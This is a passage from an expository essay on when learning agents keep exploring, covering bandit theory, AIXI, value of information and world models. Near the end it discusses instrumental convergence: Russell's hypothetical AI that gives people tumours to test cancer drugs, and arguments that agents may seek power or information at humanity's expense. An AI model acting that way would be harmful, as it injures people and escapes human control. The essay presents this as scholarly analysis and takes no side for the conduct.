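Zhu and Van Roy prove that the agent needs at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits, for every unit of expected reward. It also never needs much more than 7.6 bits per unit, because telling it which switches are positive takes about 0.63 bits per switch. The information needed for another unit of reward therefore stays between the same two limits however much the agent already earns. In the bandit with 1,024 machines, by contrast, ten bits are enough to get all the available reward.

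Common learning methods fail on the endless row. Thompson sampling, one of the most widely used, has the agent draw one possible version of the environment at random from its current beliefs and take the action that would be best in it. In any draw, about 16 percent of the untried switches come out positive, so the agent would have to turn on infinitely many of them, which the rules forbid. Limiting the row to a large number of switches makes the action legal, but the expected losses are large. Among a thousand untried switches, the agent would turn on about 159, and because the random draw gives no evidence about which switches are actually good, each would still lose one unit on average. With a million switches, the expected loss is about 159,000 units in a single step.

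The opposite approach is to fix in advance how many switches the agent will consider. With a hundred switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions, so the bit-equivalent cannot exceed a hundred bits, and the expected reward levels off at about 8.3. The agent becomes satiated because its designer has kept it from considering the rest of the row.

The method that works is to let the learning target grow. The agent first aims to learn only a few switches, ignoring the rest, and then adds more over time. Earlier work mostly used learning targets to limit what an agent learns. In *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), for example, the agent deliberately aims for a suboptimal action because identifying it takes fewer bits. Zhu and Van Roy divide time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and increase the number of switches in proportion to the length of the period. Within each period, the agent uses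 Thompson sampling on that limited set. They prove that the expected total reward then grows with the square of time, and that no agent can make the average bit-equivalent grow faster by more than a constant factor.

The proof uses very conservative constants, which allow the agent fewer than 60 switches in a period of a million steps, although an agent without noise could learn one switch per step. The designer also has to supply the schedule, and Zhu and Van Roy warn that this may make such methods fragile in practice. If the target grows too fast, the agent loses reward on switches it knows nothing about. The reward also stops growing if the target does.

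Arumugam and colleagues tested targets of increasing difficulty on a small version of the π game, in which the agent had to find only the first two digits. Ordinary Thompson sampling guessed both digits together and could take up to 90 attempts. A version that worked out the first digit and then the second needed at most 20. The experiment shows how a smaller target can speed up learning, but with only 100 possible actions, it can't show that learning would continue forever.

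### When is the next switch worth testing?

Zhu and Van Roy's definition requires only that some agent could keep turning new information into reward. Whether an agent that maximises its return would choose to do so depends on how much reward it gives up to get the information. In the linear bandit without noise, testing a new switch loses 1 unit of reward on average and then gains 0.083 at every later step, so the agent needs just over 12 later steps to recover the loss. With discounting, the test is worthwhile at any discount factor above about 0.92. The loss and the gain are the same for every switch, so an agent patient enough to test one will never stop testing. Noise increases the reward lost in learning each switch, but this increase doesn't grow as the agent learns more switches.

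The reward in this bandit has no upper limit, which might seem to explain why the search never ends. Zhu and Van Roy therefore also describe an insatiable logistic bandit, in which the sum of the switches is only a score s and the agent's expected reward is

1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The expected reward is always below 1. It is 0.5 at a score of 0 and gets closer to 1 with every increase in the score. The environment is still open-ended, because closing the remaining gap takes more and more information.

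| Expected reward | Least information it requires | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11.3 bits | |
| 0.999 | 17.9 bits | 0.009 |
| 0.9999 | 24.6 bits | 0.0009 |
| 0.99999 | 31.2 bits | 0.00009 |

Zhu and Van Roy prove these lower limits. From one row to the next, the limit rises by about 6.6 bits, while the gain in reward falls to a tenth of its previous value.

Arumugam and colleagues state that with bounded rewards, some optimal policy eventually exploits for good. Without noise, however, an agent that discounts the future need not stop testing, because the reward it loses by testing shrinks along with the reward it stands to gain. When the score s is high, the gap between the agent's expected reward and 1 is about e⁻ˢ. Testing an untried switch makes this gap about 4.5 times as large for one step, on average. Keeping the switch only if it turns out to be positive then makes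 the gap about 5.7 percent smaller at every later step. The agent therefore loses about 3.5 times the gap during the test and gains 0.057 times the gap per step afterward, so it recovers the loss after about 61 steps, however small the gap has become.

An agent with a discount factor above about 0.984 will therefore test new switches forever, even though its reward never exceeds 1. It is like the factory inspector with an endless list of faults, for whom every inspection cost half of what it brought in. Below about 0.91, an agent that tests one switch at a time tests none, because even the first isn't worth testing. Between these values, the agent tests switches for a while and then stops. At 0.95, for example, it stops once its expected reward passes about three quarters.

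So the statement about bounded rewards is too general. It holds for an agent that eventually finds it optimal to exploit, but a patient enough agent in the noise-free logistic bandit never does. The theorems on bandits with infinitely many arms assume conditions that rule this case out. *Denumerable-Armed Bandits* (Banks and Sundaram, 1992) proves that any arm an optimal strategy selects has some chance of remaining the best choice forever, if the arms are independent and each has finitely many possible payoff distributions. The logistic bandit's arms are not independent, because they are combinations of the same switches. Learning that one switch is good raises the expected payoff of every combination that includes it, and the agent can build on such a combination at the next step.

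The result also depends on the absence of noise. Suppose the agent receives either 1 or 0 at each step, and the formula gives only the probability of a 1. At a probability of 0.9999, the agent sees a 0 once in 10,000 steps on average, so leaving a new switch on for a few steps tells it almost nothing. It could learn faster by turning off enough good switches to lower the probability to about one half, but it would then lose about half a unit per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, raising the probability from 0.9999 to 1 for all future steps would be worth only about 0.01, so the agent should stop testing new switches. The same reasoning applies at any discount factor below 1 once the probability is close enough to 1.

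Zhu and Van Roy count this noisy version as open-ended too, although they prove it only for the version without noise. The label still fits, because an agent that used every second step for tests that sacrifice reward could keep raising its reward on the other steps, even though its return would be lower than that of an agent that gave up. Economists have found a similar sensitivity to detail in simpler problems of learning by experiment. In *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991) concluded that local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness, are crucial to whether the agent ever attains the highest payoff.

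The π game is the opposite case, in which a patient student always benefits on balance from more search but needs hardly any information to earn more reward. Suppose an adviser who knows the sequence reveals its first 30 digits on one randomly chosen day in a million, and the student names digits only on that day. The reward that day is 2³⁰, or about a billion, so the student averages more than 1,000 a day. The 30 digits contain about 97 bits, so the student receives an average of only about 0.0001 bits a day. If the adviser revealed a longer sequence even more rarely, the student could earn the same average reward with less information. The bit-equivalent of every reward in this game is therefore zero, and the game is not open-ended by Zhu and Van Roy's definition, even though the student always has a reason to look for the next digit.

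Both papers cover only bandits in which the facts to be learned stay the same. Zhu and Van Roy say the next step is to extend their definition to environments where actions affect later options and to environments that change over time. Neither paper shows that a practical task meets its conditions. That would require showing that the task keeps offering new facts that raise the return, and that searching for them does not come to reduce the return by more than they add.

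## What if the world keeps changing or is too large to learn?

In the examples so far, the facts stayed the same while the agent learned them. Suppose instead that the unknown machine resets with probability q before each step. After a reset, it is again equally likely to pay 1 every time or 0 every time until the next reset. The agent knows q but can't see the resets. The other machine still pays 0.6 every time.

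When the payoff was fixed, the value of a free test grew with the horizon. Now the result holds only until the next reset, which is 1/q steps away on average, and then the agent needs a new test. Each test raises the return by an average of 0.2 per step until the reset, or 0.2/q in total. If q is 0.01, that is 20 units, whether a thousand steps remain or a trillion.

If the agent can test the machine only by playing it, its best policy is to stay while the machine pays 1, switch to the known machine after a 0, and try again later. Right after a 0, the chance of a 1 on the next step is q/2, and it rises toward one half over time. The agent wastes steps if it returns too soon and leaves a good machine unused if it waits too long. For small q, the best interval between tries is about √(6/q) steps.

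| Chance of a reset per step | Steps from a 0 to the next try | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 245 | 0.798 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.776 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.723 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.626 |
| above 2/3 | never tries | 0.600 |

The interval also depends on how much reward the agent loses on a failed try: if the loss were four times as large, the agent would wait about twice as long between tries. When the reset chance is above 2/3, the good runs are too short to make up for the reward lost by trying. At exactly 2/3, a successful try starts a run of three good steps on average, each giving 0.4 more reward than the known machine. At most half of all tries succeed, so the expected gain is at most 0.6, which is also what the agent loses on the step that gives 0 reward and ends the try.

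Below that limit, a sufficiently patient agent never stops testing. At q = 0.01, a discount factor above about 0.34 is patient enough. In the bandits with fixed payoffs, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 could give up on an arm for good after one failure. The total loss from learning also now grows with the length of the task, by about 0.024 per step at q = 0.01. When the payoff was fixed, the total was 0.3.

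Yet the agent never has more than one bit to learn at a time. In Zhu and Van Roy's endless row of switches, an agent keeps adding to what it knows, whereas here the agent keeps replacing one answer with a newer one. Each test satisfies its curiosity only for a while.

### How long does information stay useful?

An agent that can choose between several tests should consider how long each result will stay true. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) call this the durability of information in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*. In their main example, an agent tosses one of two coins at each step and earns a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99 percent of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. At each step, there is a 99 percent chance that a new coin from the bag replaces it. One toss reveals which kind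 of coin the second one is, but that coin will probably be gone by the next step, so the best agent never tosses it.

Thompson sampling does badly here. In at least 49.5 percent of steps, the agent samples an environment in which the second coin always lands heads, so it tosses that coin. It earns at most 75 cents a step, while tossing only the first coin would earn 99. If there are very many replaceable coins and only one in a hundred is good, it earns at most 2 cents a step.

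Liu and colleagues propose a method called predictive sampling. The agent draws a sequence of future payoffs at random from its beliefs, works out what that future would imply about the present payoffs, and picks the option that then looks best. A future full of heads implies that a coin is good now if the coin lasts, but implies very little if the coin changes at almost every step. In the second case, the agent's estimate for the second coin stays between 0.245 and 0.755, so it always tosses the first. When the facts are fixed, the method makes the same choices as Thompson sampling.

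Liu and colleagues simulated two arms whose payoffs drifted at different speeds, and predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling in every combination they tried. But predictive sampling is a practical rule, not an exact calculation of what information is worth, and the simulated agent already knew how fast the payoffs drifted. *Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling* (2023) reports that the method does not scale efficiently and offers a version that uses neural networks.

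Liu and colleagues also measure how much there is to learn in a changing environment, by counting what current payoffs reveal about future payoffs beyond what all past payoffs already have. The total over all time can't exceed the initial uncertainty if the facts are fixed (one bit for the two machines), but it typically grows in proportion to time if they change. At q = 0.01, the resetting machine supplies about 0.035 bits per step, or 35,000 bits over a million steps.

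This supply doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to explore. At q = 0.99, the machine still supplies about 70 bits over a million steps, but the agent should never play it, because it would lose more reward getting each bit than it would gain from using it.

### Agents that never stop learning

Continual reinforcement learning refers to problems in which learning should not end. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define it precisely in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a set of basic behaviours, such as all those that a certain neural network can produce with different settings. They treat any agent as a search through this set, because at each moment it acts as one of the basic behaviours would. The search ends if the agent settles on one of them forever. A problem is continual if none of the best agents ever settles.

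Abel and colleagues give the example of an environment that switches between hidden versions of a task, with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Each version has a different best policy, so an agent that settles on one policy will be wrong after the next switch. They compared two learning programs on ten such versions, averaging over 250 runs. The program that kept adjusting its estimates by the same fraction after every step earned more reward than the one that made smaller and smaller adjustments until it effectively stopped. Both programs took a random action 15 percent of the time throughout, so the experiment shows the benefit of continuing to update but doesn't test whether an agent would choose to keep exploring.

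Whether a problem is continual also depends on the set of basic behaviours. If the set for the resetting machine contains only "always play the known machine" and "always play the unknown one", the best agent switches between them forever. If the set also contains the rule "stay on the unknown machine while it gives 1, and after a 0 wait 24 steps and try again", the best agent can follow that rule from the first step and never change it. The problem is then no longer continual, although the agent plays the machines exactly as before. Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other set of behaviours. They argue that the choice of set is not arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit which behaviours a designer can build in.

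*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed agents should keep learning, applies the definition to systems in use and likewise notes that changing the set of policies or the learning rule can change the verdict. The definition therefore addresses a slightly different question from whether curiosity stays bounded. An agent that never stops learning in this sense may get all its information without spending extra resources, while an agent that has settled on a fixed rule may keep spending resources on tests.

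### A world larger than the agent

An agent can also have endless learning to do in a world that never changes. For example, a courier who travels between the towns of a large country, but can remember the streets of only one town at a time, would have to learn the same streets again on every visit. A courier who could remember every town would have nothing left to learn after the last one. The big world hypothesis, which researchers associate with a 2024 paper by Javed and Sutton, is that the world is so much bigger than real agents that no fixed solution they can store is good enough everywhere, so, like the forgetful courier, they do better by constantly adapting to where they are.

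Earlier formal versions of the idea imposed a limit on the agent's memory or computing power. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the fact that the agent is a computation running inside its environment. One possible environment is the Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any computer program, including an agent, but the agent occupies only a finite patch of the grid, so the environment is always larger than the agent, even if the agent grows.

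Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent does worse if it stops learning, but only if it pursues a goal they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour given past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The score is high if the agent's future is complex but its past makes that future predictable. The working version of the score compares the prediction errors of a model that has stopped learning with those of one that keeps learning. If the agent's model stops changing, the two errors are equal and the score is zero. The goal's definition therefore comes close to requiring the agent to keep learning.

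This makes interactivity similar to the curiosity bonus, and Lewandowski and colleagues suggest using it as one. In their experiment, the agent observed nothing except its own actions. The networks that did best produced a constantly shifting wave of actions, which a model could predict only by continuing to learn. This served no external task, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent with a task needs endless learning. An agent on the infinite grid whose only task is to choose between two fixed machines still needs one test, and the rest of the grid doesn't affect its choice. The size of the world matters if the task keeps taking the agent to places it can't remember, as the courier's does.

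### When any computable world is possible

An agent may not know whether or how its world changes. The most general model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI initially gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, usually with more weight on simpler programs. It updates these probabilities as it observes the world and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted return. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it shows what maximising expected return means for an agent that rules out almost no environments.

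AIXI can stop exploring while it is still wrong. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this with a simpler agent that has the same aim. One of its two buttons always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 up to some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second button never switching to 1, and spreads the rest over all possible switching steps, with less for later ones. Its discount factor is 0.9.

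At the first step, there is a chance of one in four that the second button already pays. On a scale where a reward of 1 at every step counts as 1, trying it once is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying, so the agent should explore. Suppose that it tries the button at step 100 and gets 0. The chance that the button will never pay is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

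This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the button starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on. The agent with the resetting machine kept testing because it expected changes to continue at the same rate. This agent considers a change less likely the longer none has occurred, so it stops testing, even though a change remains possible.

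*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presents Laurent Orseau's theorem that, for any agent that maximises expected return over all computable environments, there is an environment in which it eventually stays half a unit below the best possible value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Orseau named this the "good enough effect", because the agent stops exploring once its current strategy is good enough that further exploration would lower its expected return.

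With unlucky starting beliefs, AIXI may never explore. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct beliefs under which the agent is about 91 percent sure that any departure from a certain routine would bring zero reward forever. Departing is then worth at most 0.09, so the agent keeps to the routine as long as it expects the routine to bring more than 0.1. It never gets evidence that this belief is wrong, because it learns to predict only the results of the actions it takes. The seller who kept charging a price of 1 was stuck for a similar reason. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate the problem.

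### The cost of guaranteed success

Someone might therefore demand an agent that is certain to do well eventually. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

best possible value from here on − agent's value from here on → 0

Cohen and colleagues (2020) show that this guarantee requires endless exploration. Suppose an agent tries some plan 50 times and then never again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the highest reward forever after the 51st try. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent must try the plan again. The same argument applies after any number of tries, so the agent must try every plan infinitely often if it keeps getting the chance.

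Some of those plans may be deadly. If each try of a plan has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will certainly be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer cause its own destruction. The proof assumes that the agent can't find a way to get nearly the highest reward forever, since it could then stop exploring. An agent that leaves dangerous plans untested gives up any guarantee of finding the best way to act. One of the researchers did this as a child when he wondered whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, but never tested it.

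The guarantee therefore forces an agent to explore forever, while maximising expected return does so only if the agent expects new information to keep gaining it more reward than it gives up by exploring. In the example of the two fixed machines, an agent that believes payoffs never change plays the unknown machine once, gets 0 and never plays it again. But an agent with the guarantee has to keep returning to that machine forever, because in some computable environment it starts paying out after the next try.

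Endless exploration can still become very rare. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent named Inq that meets the guarantee if its horizon does not keep growing. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about its environment, whether or not the knowledge is useful. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so its chance of exploring approaches zero, but exploration need not stop. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores on average about 14 times in the first million steps and 28 times in the first trillion, and the total keeps growing without limit.

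An agent with a weaker guarantee can avoid the danger. Cohen and colleagues (2020) describe an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own and instead sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, choose its action. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. However, Mentee may never find the best policy, and it is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

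## Does almost any knowledge have positive expected value for a broad goal?

The agents discussed so far mostly had to give up some reward to get information, but sometimes information is free. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that making a free observation before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. The theorem holds for any goal, so it seems to support the view that an agent with a broad goal will want to know almost everything.

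Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of the argument to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage. One of Hosiasson's examples, from 1931, is a photographer who has to decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, where the photographs will succeed only in fine weather. Suppose that the trip brings 10 units in fine weather and loses 6 in rain, that staying at home brings 0, and that fine weather and rain are equally likely. The photographer can also look at a free forecast that is right 80 percent of the time. The proof takes four steps:

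1. Find the act that is best on present beliefs. Going is worth 2 on average, so the photographer would go.
2. Suppose the photographer looks at the forecast but goes whatever it is. Going is worth 6.8 after a good forecast and −2.8 after a bad one. The average is still 2, because the photographer acts exactly as before.
3. For each forecast, switch to the best act given that forecast. This can't make the result worse. After a bad forecast, the photographer now stays at home and gets 0 instead of −2.8.
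4. Average again. No number is lower than in step 2, so the average can't be lower either. It is now 3.4, and the forecast is worth 3.4 − 2 = 1.4.

In symbols,

Σₖ P(k) × maxₐ U(a | k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(k) × U(a | k)

where P(k) is the probability of result k, and U(a | k) is the expected utility of act a after that result. Utility is a number that scores how well an outcome meets the agent's goal, as the return does for a task. The two sides are equal if a single act is best after every possible result. The observation is then harmless but worthless.

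Good applied the same argument to evidence that an agent already has on record. The agent should use all of it, as long as consulting the record takes practically no time or effort.

### When knowing more does harm

The theorem assumes that information is free. If the forecast cost 2 units, the photographer would expect to end up with 1.4 units after buying it, compared with 2 without it.

It also assumes that looking has no side effects. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello lights the match to check that it is dry, which leaves it useless when he needs it later.

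The third condition is that nobody changes their behavior because the agent has the knowledge. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) gives the example of games with a first-mover advantage, where seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If neither sees the other's choice, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the first firm knows that the second will see its output before choosing its own, the first firm makes 6 units. The second firm's best reply is then to make 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the second earns only 9. If the second firm could look in secret, the first would still make 4 units, and looking would not hurt the second firm.

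*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) shows that information in a game can have almost any combination of effects on the players. It can help both players, only the player who receives it, or only the player who doesn't, and it can also hurt both.

Skyrms points out that the agent must also trust its future reasoning. If a prisoner expects a brain parasite to make them believe the opposite of whatever they observe, they have good reason not to look. The theorem also fails for agents that judge an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, even outcomes it doesn't cause. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible thousand dollars. A mostly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. An agent that judges acts this way would refuse a free look inside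 the closed box, because after looking it would take both whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

### Why most goals give some reason to learn

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the same reasoning to ask what an agent will seek if nobody knows its goal. Each plan open to an agent gives it a lottery, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Free information may add new lotteries, but it never removes one, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and follow its old plan.

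An agent faces two closed doors, with tea behind one and coffee behind the other, and doesn't know which is which. Every plan gives it a 50 percent chance of tea. If it can first read a label, it can have tea for certain, coffee for certain, or any chance of tea in between, including the original 50 percent.

Tarsney then draws the agent's goal at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another and rules out no goal except complete indifference. An agent that prefers either tea or coffee will read the label. An agent that cares only about getting water gains nothing from the label, so it may choose at random whether to read it. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the option that makes a strictly larger set of lotteries available. If the set grows in every direction, almost every agent will choose the larger set, and will accept a small enough risk to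 get it.

Tarsney concludes that acquiring information is an instrumental goal for most final goals. This includes improving an agent's thinking so that it can extract more from the evidence it has. But Tarsney cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's objection to similar results about power, which is that power is trivially useful if its definition already excludes drawbacks. Tarsney replies that idealised results can still describe real choices approximately, but grants that information is almost never "literally free". The result is a reason to expect that most agents would accept free information, but it doesn't show how much they would give up for it.

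### Which facts can change a decision?

One way to find the facts that could change what an agent does is to draw a causal influence diagram. The diagram shows the agent's decision and goal alongside everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. According to *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022), several groups, including Everitt and others, proved in 2020 and 2021 that a test on such diagrams is complete for problems with one decision.

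The test holds fixed the decision and everything else the agent observes before making it. A fact passes if the arrows still allow it to carry information about a part of the goal that the decision affects. Information can pass along a chain of causes, or between two effects of the same cause, but not through a variable held fixed. Two separate causes of the same effect carry no information about each other unless the agent observes the effect or something that follows from it.

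Suppose a gardener is deciding how much water to take from a pond for some tomatoes, and has already measured the soil moisture. The diagram is

soil moisture → tomatoes ← watering → pond level → fish ← water temperature

with two more arrows from yesterday's rain, one to the soil moisture and one to the pond level. The gardener may care about the tomatoes alone or about the fish as well.

| Fact | Goal: tomatoes | Goal: tomatoes and fish |
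|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture | passes | passes |
| Yesterday's rain | fails | passes |
| Water temperature | fails | passes |
| Colour of the neighbour's door | fails | fails |

Knowing about yesterday's rain doesn't help with the narrow goal, because the rain affects the tomatoes only through the soil moisture, which the gardener already knows. When the goal includes the fish, knowing about the rain can help because it also affects the pond level. Knowing the water temperature can help too, because the effect of a lower pond on the fish may depend on how warm the water is.

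Adding the fish to the goal makes new facts relevant only because the gardener takes water from their pond. If the gardener used tap water, the gardener's decision would not affect the fish, and the second column would be the same as the first. Widening a goal therefore makes more facts relevant only to the extent that the agent can affect the added parts.

A fact passes if and only if at least one set of probabilities and payoffs that fits the arrows gives it positive value, so passing shows only that the fact could have value. For example, the pond's temperature passes, but measuring it is worthless if the fish survive at every temperature the pond ever reaches.

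The 2022 paper extends the test to several decisions, provided the agent remembers the important things it observed earlier. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) study agents that don't remember them. They prove that some conditions in a proposed test are necessary, but leave open whether the others are. If an agent loses track of its observations during a long task, the diagram may therefore not show which facts the agent can ignore.

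If a goal covers much of the world and the agent can affect much of it, a large share of all facts may have positive expected value for that goal. A theorem on world models addresses the separate question of how many of these facts an agent must learn to succeed.

### Why a faint hint can be worthless

Even a relevant clue is worth nothing if it is too weak to change the agent's choice, like the earlier tip about the unknown machine that was right only six times in ten. This is common when an agent has only a few options. Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Ramsey considered an agent that can instead adjust its action smoothly. If the best setting depends on whether some proposition is true, then under fairly mild assumptions any evidence that changes the proposition's probability has positive value.

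This value can be extremely small. Suppose the tomatoes need either no water or one litre, with equal probability, and the gardener loses the square of the difference between the amount poured and the amount needed. Without further information, the gardener's best choice is to pour half a litre, which gives a loss of 0.25. A hint that is right 51 percent of the time changes the best amount by only 0.01 litres and reduces the expected loss by 0.01² = 0.0001. The table assumes that getting a hint adds 0.001 to the loss for each percentage point of accuracy above 50.

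| Accuracy of the hint | Value | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | −0.0009 |
| 55% | 0.0025 | 0.005 | −0.0025 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Every hint in the table has positive value, but the gardener should not buy one that is right less than 60 percent of the time. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this in 1984. Chade and Schlee (2001) explain in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when the agent has none. If the information is useful at all, its marginal value must then rise over some range. An agent facing a constant price per unit therefore buys either a substantial amount or none.

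The conditions require the quality of the information to improve gradually from nothing, and the agent's best action to change gradually with it. They fail if the agent starts out undecided between two very different actions, because even a faint hint can then decide between them. Chade and Schlee call their versions of the conditions strong, but conclude that the effect is hard to rule out in a fairly general model.

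A broader goal doesn't always make information more valuable. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition that depends only on how a source produces its signals. If a source meets it, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, whatever the agent wants.

The result depends on how one measures an amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, uses measures such as the expected reduction in uncertainty, and assumes that the agent gets the most useful information of each amount. The first small amount then has positive marginal value whenever the agent faces a real choice. In the example of the two machines, a 1 percent chance of seeing the full test result is worth 1 percent of 2, or 0.02, and provides 0.01 bits on average. A tip that is right 56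 percent of the time also provides about 0.01 bits but is worth nothing. An agent that can choose its sources should therefore sometimes prefer a small chance of a decisive answer to a weak hint that it is sure to get.

### Is a useful fact worth the time?

Suppose two facts each have a one-in-a-million chance of improving a decision. The first would improve it by a billion units, so learning it is worth 1,000 units on average. The second would improve it by 10 units, so learning it is worth 0.00001 units on average. Both values are positive, but suppose checking either fact takes a second that the agent could have used to gain 0.001 units. That is far less than the first fact is worth but a hundred times what the second is worth, so an agent that knew these numbers would check only the first.

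A larger goal doesn't necessarily change which facts are worth checking. Suppose the agent runs a million greenhouses instead of one, and its time is worth a million times as much because everything it works out applies to all of them. A fact about tomatoes in general is also worth a million times as much, so checking it is as good a use of a second as before. But a fact about one particular greenhouse is worth the same as before, while the second needed to check it is now worth a million times as much.

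A goal with many different parts can keep the agent busy longer. If one task has 500 facts worth checking and the agent can check 1,000 a day, it finishes in half a day. A hundred such tasks that share no facts would take 50 days. The agent still finishes, unless the tasks keep producing new facts worth checking.

So far the agent has known the chance that each fact will be useful. In practice, it often can't foresee what a fact might be good for. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of an odd-looking patch of dirt that hides treasure. Someone with an instinct for curiosity might dig there for no particular reason. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent without that instinct could also decide to dig, by calculation. It could study past cases in which aimless investigation proved useful, estimate how often this happens for each kind of oddity, and set aside time for such investigations.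 It might always look into a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort.

If one in 10,000 odd patches hides treasure worth 5,000 units, each patch is worth 0.5 units on average, and the agent should dig wherever digging costs less than that, even without knowing what it will find. If it stops finding treasure, it should lower its estimate and dig less. If surprises keep turning up, it may keep digging indefinitely, as the agent with the resetting machine kept testing.

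This reply works best for discoveries that are common enough to learn from. If only one fact in a million of some kind is useful, an agent would have to check about a million of them to find one. Until then, it could easily mistake a chance of one in a million for one in a billion. With a billion units at stake, each fact would have an expected value of 1,000 units in the first case and 1 unit in the second. How much such an agent explores may therefore depend mostly on the beliefs it starts with.

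### Would an agent pursue everything useful to it?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that people often conflate three claims about what agents will seek. The first is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. The third is that these agents would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

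Thorstad writes mainly about power, but one of his examples concerns information. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test millions of compounds. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, whether it would do this if it were a superintelligent computer with that goal. It said no, because of the harm. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a model would act during a long task, and weaker still for a much more capable system. But the example shows why Good's theorem doesn't settle whether an agent should seek the information. If the agent's goal counts the harm to patients, the information isn't free in the theorem's sense, and the agent may decide that it isn't worth getting. An agent whose goal ignores the harm has no such reason to hold back, as with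 the test that meant breaking open someone else's machine.

Thorstad also objects to a theorem about power by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem concerns what is best for most of the goals an agent might have, and Thorstad argues that we can infer little from it about what an agent with a particular goal will do. This objection is weaker against Good's theorem, which applies to each goal separately. But Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption, and Thorstad notes that it may not be obvious that it holds for artificial agents.

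## How much of the world must an agent learn to pursue long and varied goals?

Even if most facts have some value for a broad goal, an agent might not need to know many of them to succeed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how little an agent can know and still do well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The agent must have an accurate world model, meaning an estimate of every transition probability in its environment. A transition probability is the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state.

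The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the probabilities of moving between them never change, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent always sees which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of n sub-goals, where n is called the goal's depth. The agent must achieve some sub-goals immediately or on the next step, and others eventually. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

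An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed half the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.2 must succeed at least 40 percent of the time.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability P, and the door closes again after each press. The proof offers the robot a choice between two goals that it can't both achieve:

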